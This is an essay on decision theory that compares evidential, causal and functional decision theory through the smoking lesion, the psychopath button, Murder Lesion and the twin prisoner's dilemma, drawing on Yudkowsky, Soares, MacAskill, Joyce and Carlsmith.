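CDT uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, because neither act affects it. Before she learns anything about herself, that probability is 0.2.

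Smoking: $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000,000 = −$199,000

Refraining: −0.2 × $1,000,000 = −$200,000

So EDT recommends refraining, while CDT favours smoking by $1,000. Refraining seems pointless, since she would give up something she enjoys and be just as likely to get cancer. *An odd decision theory* (Pruss 2025) makes EDT's advice look even stranger by replacing smoking with a choice between ice-cream flavours. If a gene causes a horrible death and also makes people very likely to pick one flavour, EDT recommends the other flavour, no matter how much worse it tastes.

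Lewis used Newcomb's problem to accuse EDT of "managing the news", meaning that it recommends acts for what they would indicate, even when they do nothing to bring it about. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think he picked the wrong case, because FDT and Meacham's cohesive theory also recommend one-boxing. The lesion is a better test, since the cancer doesn't depend on how the agent decides.

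### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that a real smoker would know more about herself. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, she can get evidence about whether she has it by noticing whether she wants a cigarette, and smoking would then give her no further evidence. This is called the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle", that the lesion is supposed to produce.

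Suppose that 80% of people with the lesion feel an urge to smoke, and 20% of people without it do too. People nearly always act on the urge, and the exceptions are unrelated to the lesion. An agent who feels the urge has a 50% chance of having the lesion whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth −$499,000 to her and refraining −$500,000. If she doesn't feel the urge but would still enjoy smoking just as much, the figures are about −$57,800 and −$58,800. EDT therefore recommends smoking in both cases.

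Not every common cause produces a feeling, so Eells gave a more general argument, which *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) examines in detail. Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she accepts this assumption and knows her own beliefs and desires, she already has all the evidence about the cause that the act could provide. EDT then agrees with CDT, including in Newcomb's problem, so an evidential decision theorist who uses the argument to justify smoking also has to take both boxes and give up the million.

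One objection is that people don't always know what they want. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model, the lesion changes the agent's preferences and she can't observe them. Eells objected that this is contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the problem is unfair to EDT in another way. If everyone followed EDT and refrained, smoking wouldn't be correlated with the lesion, and EDT would give nobody a reason to refrain. An EDT follower can face the problem only among people who decide differently from her, and she must not know that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that philosophers drop the example.

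Knowing her desires may not be enough either, because people don't always do what they decide to do. According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, the defence also requires any slips between choice and act to be symmetric. Suppose the lesion sometimes makes people light a cigarette absent-mindedly after deciding not to. If an agent who knows her desires and has decided to refrain then found herself smoking, that would still be evidence that she has the lesion.

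Skyrms raised a different problem, about how an agent comes to know her final beliefs and desires. Huttegger presents his argument for Newcomb's problem, but the arithmetic is the same for the lesion:

1. The agent starts out undecided. Smoking would be strong evidence of the lesion, so refraining looks better and she becomes more confident that she will refrain.
2. As she becomes more confident, she learns about her own attitudes, and her act tells her less about the lesion. The gap between the probability of the lesion given smoking and its probability given refraining shrinks.
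3. When the gap reaches 0.001, the $1,000 she would gain by smoking exactly balances the bad news, which is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000. Neither act looks better, so she stops deliberating.

She ends up almost sure that she will refrain, but not certain. If she had started out nearly certain that she would smoke, she would have become fully certain of it. CDT rules out refraining whatever she believes at the start, so the two theories still disagree.

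Eells answered by adding that the agent feels an urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that this creates a new decision theory, because EDT includes no such attitude. In his own model, the agent keeps learning about herself even when the two acts are tied. The gap then falls below 0.001, smoking looks better, and she ends up certain that she will smoke. This answers Skyrms, but it assumes that deliberation eventually reveals everything she could learn from her act. Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict if she doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent.

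In some cases, EDT gives questionable advice even to an agent with perfect self-knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But if the probability of termites is t, being disposed to pay costs her an average of (1 − t) × $1,000 and leaves t unchanged. CDT and FDT recommend refusing.

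### Why a lesion differs from a scanned disposition

Gibbard and Harper thought we have to treat the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem alike. In both, something the agent can't affect settles whether she gets the equivalent of $1,000,000, and she then chooses whether to take a guaranteed $1,000. On their view, a consistent person can two-box and smoke, or one-box and refrain, but can't one-box and smoke. The EDT and CDT calculations do carry over from one problem to the other if we rename the acts and outcomes.

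But the agent's disposition has different effects in the two problems. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a brain scanner, the disposition to one-box causes the scanner's reading, which leads the being to put the million in the box. The disposition to smoke causes only smoking, while the lesion causes both the disposition and the cancer. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining a follower of CDT who is offered two binding commitments. She would commit to one-boxing before the prediction, just as she would pay for the one-boxing pill. She would refuse to commit to never smoking, even before the cancer had spread, because it would cost her $1,000 and do nothing for her health.

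This also affects what "the best disposition" means in the reduction of ought. People disposed to refrain from smoking are healthier on average, so the agent ought to refrain if the best disposition is the one whose owners do best. She ought to smoke if it is the one that would benefit her most. Someone who accepts the reduction should prefer the second definition, because acquiring a disposition to refrain wouldn't prevent cancer.

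A causal decision theorist can accept that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ before the prediction, but will say they are alike by the time the agent acts. FDT treats them differently even then. If the agent's decision procedure gave a different output, a predictor who models her reasoning would probably have made a different prediction, but her chance of cancer would be unchanged, because the lesion doesn't compute her decision. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing and smoking.

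### Predictors who use correlations

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this answer makes FDT recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. She could base her prediction on nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box, or on the agent's past behaviour. She could also paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and count on the agent being unable to resist it.

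Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for Scots and leaves it empty for English people. Followers of FDT take both boxes, so a Scottish one gets $1,001,000 and an English one gets $1,000. But a follower of EDT also takes both boxes if she knows her nationality and knows that the predictor considers nothing else, because her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. So this case doesn't show that followers of FDT miss out on money that followers of EDT would win.

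In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, nobody tells the agent how the predictor works, so an FDT follower has to consider the possibility that it is modelling her. If it is, and it is right 99% of the time, one-boxing raises the probability that the box is full by 0.98. If it isn't, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value if the probability that the predictor is modelling her exceeds about one in a thousand. So FDT can recommend one-boxing in many more cases than MacAskill's argument suggests.

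Past behaviour is harder to classify. If the agent followed FDT when she faced the same problem before, her earlier choice came from the same procedure, so a different output might also mean a different record. But if her record only shows that she tends to grab whatever is in front of her, it is more like nationality.

The theories do disagree if the predictor uses something the agent can't check in herself, such as a gene. Suppose 99% of one-boxers have a gene that leads the predictor to fill the box, and 99% of two-boxers lack it. If the agent doesn't know whether she has the gene, EDT recommends one-boxing and FDT recommends two-boxing. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing here. MacAskill thinks they would lose much of their original motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He is right if the case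 rests on the fact that one-boxers get rich. But people who refrain from smoking are healthier, and FDT's defenders don't count that in favour of refraining. They need to argue that only some ways of doing well count in favour of the agent's decision.

### From a cause to a predictor in small steps

MacAskill also doubts that there is a sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose a physical process S makes people likely to one-box and also puts money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing, because S is like the lesion. Now suppose S no longer affects the boxes directly. Instead, someone sees that S will make the agent one-box and fills the agent's box. FDT's followers will presumably now want to one-box, but it seems arbitrary that adding a person to the causal chain should matter so much, when that person might understand almost nothing of what they are doing. We could also make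 S slightly more complicated at each step until it becomes a full predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation.

A defender of FDT can say that adding a person makes no difference by itself. A doctor who sees a lesion on a scan and puts money in a box because of it isn't computing the patient's decision any more than the lesion is. So FDT would recommend two-boxing unless something in the chain tracked the patient's reasoning.

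The gradual change in S is a harder case. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens the connection between the prediction and the act without removing it. Let d be how much more likely the box is to be full if the agent's procedure gives "one-box" than if it gives "two-box". One-boxing is better when d × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which is when d is above 0.001. The two acts are worth the same at that threshold, so a tiny change in S makes only a tiny difference to their values. EDT's recommendation similarly changes when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. But if FDT requires S to run exactly the agent's algorithm, a tiny change in S could turn a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing into a huge advantage for one-boxing. FDT's defenders therefore need a connection that comes in degrees, and they haven't yet explained how to measure it.

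In his 2026 post, Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT's defenders can't use correlation to measure what depends on an algorithm's output. Suppose we estimate what would happen if an agent's algorithm gave a certain output by asking what she would expect if she learned that it did. Learning that her algorithm will output "smoke" is evidence that she has the lesion, so FDT would recommend refraining, just as EDT does. Counting only correlations with other algorithms wouldn't always avoid this result. Suppose a separate algorithm checks people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it, and makes them more likely to smoke. The revised theory would again recommend refraining.

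He also compares two predictors in a world where a gene makes people likely to two-box. One checks for the gene, and the other simulates the agent. The simulation is wrong exactly when people act against their genes, so both predictors always make the same forecast. He thinks FDT recommends two-boxing with the gene checker and one-boxing with the simulator, which seems arbitrary.

Commenters replied that FDT recommends two-boxing with both. If the simulation is wrong whenever someone acts against her genes, its output follows her genes, so a different decision wouldn't change the output. They are right if the forecast would have been the same had she decided differently. But two predictors with identical records could differ in what they would have forecast in other circumstances, and FDT would then treat them differently. CDT also relies on facts beyond the record, since knowing who smoked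 and who got cancer doesn't by itself show what caused what. The problem is harder for FDT, which requires saying what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output. Another reply to the post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, accepts that FDT may be poorly defined and proposes building well-defined variants that do the same job.

### A lesion that changes the algorithm

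So far the lesion has worked by giving people an urge, but it could also change the algorithm that weighs their urges. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model, smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and −$1 to people without it. Since a decision function works partly from preferences, the two groups run different functions, and nobody can tell by introspection which one they have.

Suppose an agent has the lesion but doesn't know it. She considers what would happen if the function she is running gave a different output. If p is the probability that she has the lesion, this function controls her act with probability p. Smoking is therefore worth p × $1,000 more than not smoking, or $200 when p is 0.2. The probability of cancer is the same for both outputs, because the output doesn't affect which function she was born with.

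An agent that imagines setting its own circuitry would instead refrain from smoking, although refraining does not remove the lesion. If the lesion is in the part of the brain that makes decisions, imagining a non-smoker's circuitry could mean imagining that the lesion is gone, and the cancer with it. Setting the circuitry and setting the algorithm's output led to the same act in the case of Joe and the brain scanner, but they lead to different acts here.

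The lesion could also damage the agent's ability to reason. *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* includes the objection that the problem would then be ill defined, because the agent might be unable, or only sometimes able, to carry out some strategies. If the lesion makes every deliberation end in smoking, telling the agent to refrain is pointless.

If choosing is an algorithm giving its output, someone whose lesion rewrote her algorithm still chooses to smoke. But we might instead say that the lesion took the choice away from her. We can't settle which description is right by pointing out that something caused her algorithm, since genes and upbringing shape everyone's. A reductionist therefore needs to explain which changes give a person a new algorithm and which stop her from choosing at all.

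### The psychopath button

Ignoring what an act indicates seems sensible in the smoking lesion, but reckless in cases that the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007. In the one that Schwarz discusses, pressing a button will kill all psychopaths. You would like them all dead unless you are one. You are confident that you aren't, but also that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose pressing a button would kill all psychopaths, and you think there is a 1% chance that you are one. Killing the psychopaths is worth 10 to you if you aren't one, and dying is worth −500. CDT values pressing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so it seems to recommend pressing. But if 95% of people who press are psychopaths, pressing should make you think you have probably just killed yourself. Using that 95% figure, pressing is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 500 = −474.5. EDT uses this second calculation and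 recommends not pressing.

Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, just as smoking doesn't give anyone the lesion. But smoking is better by $1,000 whether or not you have the lesion, while pressing is better only if you aren't a psychopath. Pressing is therefore evidence about what pressing will cause, and a causal decision theorist can't dismiss that evidence as irrelevant to the choice.

### Waiting until deliberation is stable

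*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) answers Egan using another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion. An agent is pointing a gun at King Alfred, whose death would bring about a golden age. If she shoots and misses, Alfred will have her tortured. A lesion found in 30% of people makes their hands tremble, so they would miss, but 70% of people with the lesion have the nerve to shoot. People without it never miss, but only 10% of them shoot. Killing Alfred is worth 10, missing −10, and not shooting 0.

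Shooting is worth 10 − 20 × P(lesion). This is 4 at the start, so CDT seems to recommend shooting. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so once she is sure she will shoot, shooting is worth −5. Only 12.5% of people who don't shoot have it, so once she is sure she won't shoot, shooting is worth 7.5. Neither act is "ratifiable", because whichever one she settles on, she then prefers the other.

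Joyce denies that CDT implies she should shoot. On his view, she uses CDT to evaluate the acts given her present beliefs, but she should act on that evaluation only if it includes all her evidence about what her acts would cause and is consistent with her being confident that she will do what is best. Her initial evaluation fails both conditions, because shooting looks best only while she thinks she probably won't shoot. When she notices that she prefers shooting, she should raise her probability that she has the lesion. Once that probability reaches 0.5, both acts have an expected value of 0, further deliberation changes nothing, and she may rationally do either.

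Joyce argues that tossing a coin wouldn't help, because using a coin is no evidence about the lesion. The probability of the lesion would stay at 0.3, and shooting would still look better than leaving the choice to the coin. The published version, Joyce (2012), sets the value of missing at −30, which moves the tie between shooting and not shooting to a lesion probability of 0.25.

How she reaches the stable state depends on how she thinks of her own choices. If she thinks the lesion doesn't restrict her growing inclination to shoot, she can allow that she is more likely than most people to shoot whether or not she has the lesion, and she ends up with a 60% probability of shooting. If she holds instead that without the lesion her chance of shooting is still only 10%, however inclined she feels, she ends up at 40%. Joyce links the first approach to a libertarian view of free will, on which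 background causes don't restrict choices, and the second to compatibilism, on which a choice can be free even though it has such causes. He prefers the compatibilist approach but admits that he has no principled argument against the other.

His slogan is that "decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions". This changes what is evaluated, but it doesn't reduce what an agent ought to do to the agent's dispositions or algorithm. He evaluates the agent's state at the end of deliberation, whereas Gauthier evaluated a disposition that was useful earlier.

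Noticing her preference probably shouldn't make the agent think she has the lesion. Joyce stipulates that exactly 30% of the people who know the facts and share her beliefs have it. If they all reason as she does, they all start out preferring to shoot, so her preference is no evidence that she is more likely than the rest to have the lesion. Feeling the nerve to shoot would be evidence, as in the tickle defence, but not everyone who prefers to shoot has the nerve.

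Joyce's answer also doesn't support Egan's verdict that only refraining is rational. On the compatibilist approach, the agent ends up thinking that if she shoots, there is an 87.5% chance that she has the lesion and will miss. EDT therefore values shooting at −7.5, while Joyce's CDT permits it. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* also rejects Egan's counterexample, arguing that Egan judges CDT by a different description of the case from the one CDT uses. But it accepts that CDT can recommend unratifiable acts, and sees this as a problem for how people form intentions. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* concludes that CDT needs no modification.

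The remaining complaint is that people who shoot are usually tortured, which resembles the one-boxer's complaint that two-boxers usually get $1,000. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either.

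## The twin prisoner's dilemma: when two agents run the same algorithm

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, as in the smoking lesion problem, nobody examines the agent. But here her act is correlated with the decision of someone who reasons as she does, rather than with a disease. An agent and her exact copy sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each can either have the organizers give the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for herself. Each cares only about her own money, and both know that they think alike. The table shows what the agent receives.

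| | Her twin gives | Her twin takes |
|---|---|---|
| She gives | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, giving is cooperating and taking is defecting. A follower of CDT takes the $1,000, because her choice has no effect on her twin and taking leaves her $1,000 richer either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. A follower of EDT gives, because her giving would be excellent evidence that her twin is giving too, and each leaves with $1,000,000.

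### A Newcomb problem without a scanner

In 1979 Lewis argued that this kind of prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The payoffs in the table are the same as those for one-boxing and two-boxing. In both problems the agent can take $1,000 or leave it, and she may also get a million, which her act can't affect. She gets the million only if some process that reliably matches her choice produces the result "leave the $1,000". In Newcomb's problem that process is the predictor's forecast, and here it is the twin's deliberation, which could happen before, during or after her own. The arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing don't depend on the process happening before she chooses, or on anyone making a prediction.

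The equivalence doesn't show which answer is right. Lewis was a two-boxer, so he thought the agent should take the $1,000, but a one-boxer can use the same argument to conclude that she should give. The equivalence does make Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as a story about a being with strange powers, because people often have to choose alongside others who think much as they do.

An agent that decides by imagining that it sets its own circuitry acts differently once the scanner is removed. It one-boxed when a being scanned Joe's brain, because different circuitry would have led to a different scan. But its circuitry has no effect on its twin's. The copying process made the two alike, and the agent ignores whatever produced its circuitry when it imagines setting it. It therefore treats the twin's act as fixed and takes the $1,000. An agent that instead imagines setting the output of the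 computation both twins carry out gives its twin the million.

The same difference appears if someone offers the agent a pill that would dispose her to give. If she took it before the copying, it would make both twins givers, so by CDT's standard it would be worth up to $999,000. If she took it after the copying, it would change only her, and she would end up $1,000 poorer whatever her twin did. In the hitchhiker case and Newcomb's problem, the best disposition benefits the agent because somebody responds to it, but here nobody does. So if "the best disposition" means the one that would benefit her most, reducing ought to dispositions gives her no reason to give once the copy exists, though reducing ought to algorithms might.

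### From superrationality to timeless decision theory

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the reasoning that leads twins to cooperate "superrationality". If equally rational people face the same symmetrical choice, they will reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best if they all pick it. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) connected the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem as part of an attempt to explain how purely mechanical beings can make genuine choices. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) presented his theory as a formal version of superrationality.

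Timeless decision theory (TDT) adds abstract computations to causal graphs. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, explains why an ordinary graph isn't enough, using an example adapted from Yudkowsky:

1. Mayan engineers build a calculator out of cords and pegs. In Song Dynasty China, mapmakers who have never had any contact with them automate the abacus. Both groups set their machines to multiply 758,439 by 990,452.
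2. Before we see either answer, we don't know whether its third digit is odd or even, so we give each possibility a probability of 0.5.
3. A graph of physical causes has no arrow between the machines. If we use it, learning that the Chinese machine shows an odd third digit leaves the probability for the Mayan machine at 0.5. That is clearly wrong, since two working calculators will agree.
4. Adding a shared physical cause doesn't solve the problem. Once we know how both machines work, that knowledge screens off any such cause, and the graph again treats their outputs as independent. But we still don't know the product.
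5. Altair therefore adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each machine's output. Learning one output now tells us about the product, and so about the other output.

(The product is 751,197,424,428, so the third digit is 1. But someone who hasn't worked this out can still be sure that the machines will agree.)

A follower of TDT adds a node like this for the output of her own decision procedure and draws arrows from it to every act that results from that procedure. She then treats this node as her choice, so she imagines both twins giving or both taking.

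The calculator example shows that a graph of physical causes leaves out something a sensible person would believe, but it doesn't show which node an agent should set. Yudkowsky points out that someone can use his diagrams without accepting his decision rule. A causal decision theorist could use the extra node to predict what her twin will do and still evaluate her own act by its effects.

### What functional decision theory computes

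Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the calculators subjunctive dependence. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case. If a clerk in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the clerk had bought a green one.

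FDT uses this relation in the way that CDT uses causation. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, each theory tells the agent to choose the act a that makes a certain expected value as high as possible:

EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is her probability distribution, and G is her graph of what depends on what. A follower of CDT sets her physical act, whereas a follower of FDT sets the output of the function she is computing. Because x is an input to that function, an agent who had observed something else would set a different variable. The twins observe nothing that distinguishes their situations, so they both set the same variable.

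The rule looks circular, since the agent has to consider FDT's output in order to work out FDT's output. But all she needs is a variable that stands for the output, much as we can write x for the solution of an equation before solving it. The agent then reasons as follows:

1. Her graph has a node for the function's output, with an arrow to her own act and an arrow to her twin's act. The two acts together determine the payoff.
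2. She sets the node to "give". Both twins give, and she gets $1,000,000.
3. She sets the node to "take". Both twins take, and she gets $1,000.
4. The first result is better, so the function's output is "give", and she gives.

After reasoning this far, she may be tempted to take the $1,000, since her twin is about to give. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same temptation in Newcomb's problem. But she can take only if the function outputs "take", and her twin is computing the same function. So when she imagines giving in to the temptation, she also imagines her twin doing so.

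A causal decision theorist will ask why she should imagine that. Yudkowsky and Soares use the distinction between types and tokens to describe the disagreement. A page with the word "yes" printed twice contains two tokens of one type. A follower of CDT chooses the token, her own act in this room, while a follower of FDT chooses the type.

Reducing choice to an algorithm's output is ambiguous, because "the algorithm gives its output" could describe an event in one brain or the fact that a mathematical function has a certain value. A causal decision theorist can agree that her choosing is her brain producing an output, and add that her twin's brain produces its own. She can therefore reject functional decision theory without believing in anything beyond brains and what they compute. The argument for cooperating requires the second reading, and also a reason to think that what she ought to do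 depends on the function's value and not just on the event in her brain.

### When the twin may not be a mirror

Suppose the twin computes the same function as the agent with probability q. Otherwise the twin's act is independent of hers, and the twin gives with probability r. FDT then values the two acts like this:

Giving: [q + (1 − q) × r] × $1,000,000

Taking: (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

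If we subtract the second from the first, the terms in r cancel, and giving is worth q × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than taking, so giving is better when q is above 0.001. EDT has the same threshold if her act is equally good evidence about the twin's act. Under CDT, taking is $1,000 better whatever q is.

The threshold matches the one for Newcomb's problem. If r is 0.5, a twin with q equal to 0.001 acts as the agent does 50.05% of the time, which is the accuracy the predictor needed to exceed for EDT to favour one-boxing. The threshold is low because a million dollars is a thousand times the $1,000 the agent gives up. If each twin could give the other only $2,000, q would have to be above 0.5.

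Since r cancels, the other player's generosity makes no difference. Altair notes that a follower of TDT defects against someone she knows will always cooperate. A TDT follower gives to her twin because her decision affects what she should expect from the twin, not out of kindness or gratitude.

Soares has a more general argument, which divides the problem by whether the other party mirrors the agent's reasoning. The rival theories all agree on how to combine the two cases. If the twin mirrors her, giving is better by $999,000, and if not, taking is better by $1,000. Weighting these figures by the probabilities of the two cases, q and 1 − q, gives the threshold of 0.001 again. So anyone who rejects the result has to deny that she should give to a perfect mirror, and can't just say that real people never match perfectly. But causal decision theorists think she should take the $1,000 even if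 she is certain that her twin will do whatever she does, so the low threshold matters only to people who already think she should give to a perfect twin.

Schwarz takes the causal side in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version, a prisoner and her clone each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. He thinks a selfish prisoner should confess, but he admits that the success of prisoners who stay silent raises a real question about why evolution wouldn't have favoured them. He answers that evolution could have changed what they want instead of how they decide. If a prisoner cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, she counts two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case. Silence is then better if the clone is silent and no worse if the clone confesses, so CDT recommends it too.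 This explains how cooperative agents could arise without FDT, but it doesn't help decide what a selfish prisoner should do.

### Who controls the whiteboard

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines that you are a deterministic AI system that cares only about its own money. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and give both of you exactly the same inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you then chooses between sending the other a million dollars and taking a thousand for yourself. Carlsmith thinks you should send the million. He argues that if you want certain words to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you only have to write them on your own. The copy might have run yesterday, so he concludes that you can "control" events you have no causal contact with, including past ones, which he calls "wild and disorienting".

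One reader objected that the copy is a deterministic machine whose own state fully explains what it does, so you play no part in the explanation. This is right about causes, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that a signal passes between the rooms. But his use of "control" is also strange because the copy could say just as truly that it controls you, whereas a car doesn't control its driver.

Soares agrees with Carlsmith that you should send the million, but replied that neither copy controls the other, because the same algorithm controls both. If an algorithm runs in several bodies, he sees no further fact about which one is really "you". In his view, all of those bodies move when you act, and this seems like remote control only if you think of yourself as just one of them.

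He also distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part of her. Many different people would make the same choice in a simple game such as a stag hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who goes after one alone catches nothing. Two people who recognize the game may do the same short calculation and both choose the stag. But only a complete copy of a person would draw the same silly picture on the whiteboard to make a child laugh, because much more of her goes into the drawing.

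Soares therefore denies that he, with all his memories and quirks, can control the past. He thinks his decision procedure controls what follows each time it runs, and some of those runs may be in his past. He compares himself to a long calculation that contains a shorter one. Suppose you check whether 7 divides 1,331 and place a bet based on the answer. Later, someone else works out whether 1,331 is prime and, along the way, checks whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that the second person's longer calculation caused your bet.

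When Carlsmith asked whether he controls his algorithm's output, Soares answered that the algorithm controls Carlsmith's output. Soares argued that Carlsmith can't make two-boxing the better option by his theory's standard, or make the theory choose anything but the better option. Soares allowed that someone still torn between theories puts much more of herself into the decision, so that her algorithm and her whole self are nearly the same thing. Carlsmith still identified with his whole self, and thought their disagreement might partly be about the best way to talk.

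Their exchange suggests that reducing choice to an algorithm involves a trade-off. If an agent's algorithm includes everything that could influence her, her choice is plausibly its output, but almost nobody else runs it. Many people may run the same short calculation, but its output may not settle what she does, since she could get bored or lose her nerve. Soares answers that anyone who thinks she can override her algorithm has misidentified the part of her that decides. But if the algorithm is by definition whatever settles her choice, she can't assume that someone else who does the same short calculation is running the same algorithm.

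His view of identity also creates a problem for the example, because the dilemma depends on the twins being selfish. If both bodies are equally "you", it is unclear why you should want money for one and not the other. If you care about both equally, giving costs you $1,000 and gains you $1,000,000 whatever the other body does, so CDT recommends giving. CDT and FDT disagree about the twin case only if each twin can care about her own future separately, so FDT's defenders should not base the case for giving on the claim that the twins are one person.

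### People who are similar but not identical

Real people are never exact copies, so it matters a great deal whether FDT applies to people who are merely similar. In Altair's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent draws a node for each algorithm her opponent might be using and gives each a probability. This works if the opponent is definitely using one of them, but Altair admits that nobody has a mechanical method for placing such nodes or assigning their probabilities.

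In his 2026 critique, Bentham's Bulldog argues that no such method is possible. He asks whether your brother's algorithm would give a different output if yours did, or whether a change in the language model Claude Opus 4.6 would mean a change in its successor, 4.7. He understands how one twin's cooperation can be evidence about the other's, but he doesn't see how there could be a fact, beyond this evidence, about how a slightly different function would behave if yours behaved differently.

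Soares's distinction between people and their decision procedures offers a partial answer. Two procedures can differ in general and still go through the same steps on a particular problem, as in the stag hunt. If so, the agent needs only q, the probability that the other person is working through this problem as she is, and not a measure of how similar their minds are overall. This answer doesn't cover two people who reach the same decision by reasoning that only partly overlaps.

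The question also matters in ethics. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophical Perspectives*, describes Molly, a voter who prefers Stephen to Leopold in a presidential election. Her vote almost certainly won't decide the election, so if we judge her act by its own consequences, perhaps she should stay home. But if enough of Stephen's supporters reason this way, he may lose.

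Rule consequentialists deal with such cases by asking what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a certain rule. Brad Hooker, a leading defender of the view, takes "nearly everyone" to mean 90% of people, though he has worried about how to justify a figure. The paper proposes that we still judge individual acts, but take into account "algorithmic dependencies", which are roughly dependencies between the outputs of different people's decision procedures. How many others we should imagine staying home then depends on how many of them decide as Molly does. This replaces an arbitrary percentage with a question about actual voters, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks questions of this kind have no answer.

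### The calculator with reversed signs

FDT assumes, even for exact copies, that there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill denies this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign machine works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machine does the same calculation as ours in a different notation. The machine's inner workings don't determine which description is right. So whether a predictor has run your algorithm may depend on how we read its symbols, and FDT would recommend one-boxing on one reading and two-boxing on another.

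MacAskill adds that a theory of physical computation may not help, because most such theories imply that any physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the steps of FDT under some interpretation, supposing that FDT gave a different output would also mean supposing a different economy.

A commenter on the 2026 critique replied that the two calculators do run the same algorithm in the sense that matters, because knowing what one shows helps you work out what the other shows. He admits that this test works only when the calculation is hard enough for the help to be noticeable. But a deliberating agent doesn't yet know her own output, so she can use the test to find her twins. He gives the example of twins in a red room and a blue room. One twin's program is written in C, and the other's is written in an invented language that swaps capital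 and small letters. The first twin can prove that swapping the colours or the letters never changes what the program does, so if she cooperates, she can infer that the other twin does too.

This deals with the reversed signs, since a simple rule translates one display into the other. It probably deals with the economy too. With a complicated enough code we could read FDT's steps into almost anything, but we would have to know the steps already to write the code, so knowing FDT's output wouldn't help us predict the economy. A problem with this reply is that it makes subjunctive dependence partly a fact about the limits of whoever is reasoning, because how much one output helps them work out another depends on what they can already calculate. Someone who could do any calculation instantly would learn nothing about one machine from the other.

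The test also needs to exclude the smoking lesion, since knowing that someone smokes helps us work out whether she will get cancer. We may be able to do this using a difference between the lesion case and Altair's calculators. Once we know whether a person has the lesion, we learn nothing more about cancer from the fact that she smokes. But even when we know exactly how both calculators are built, we can still learn what one will show by looking at the other, until we do the multiplication ourselves. Twins are like the calculators in this respect.

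Bentham's Bulldog raises another puzzle about sameness. Suppose someone has been psychologically identical to you until now, and defects. It seems you should defect too. But if you defect, you are running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect. This circular reasoning depends on holding the other person's defection fixed, which a follower of FDT doesn't do if the two of you are computing the same function. She will say cooperating was the better output and you both got it wrong. If your minds can diverge by chance at the last moment, your choices aren't certain to match, and the calculation with q applies.

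### Supposing that a mathematical truth is false

If FDT outputs "give" in the twin problem, that is as necessary as 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. To evaluate taking, the agent has to suppose that the function outputs "take", which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

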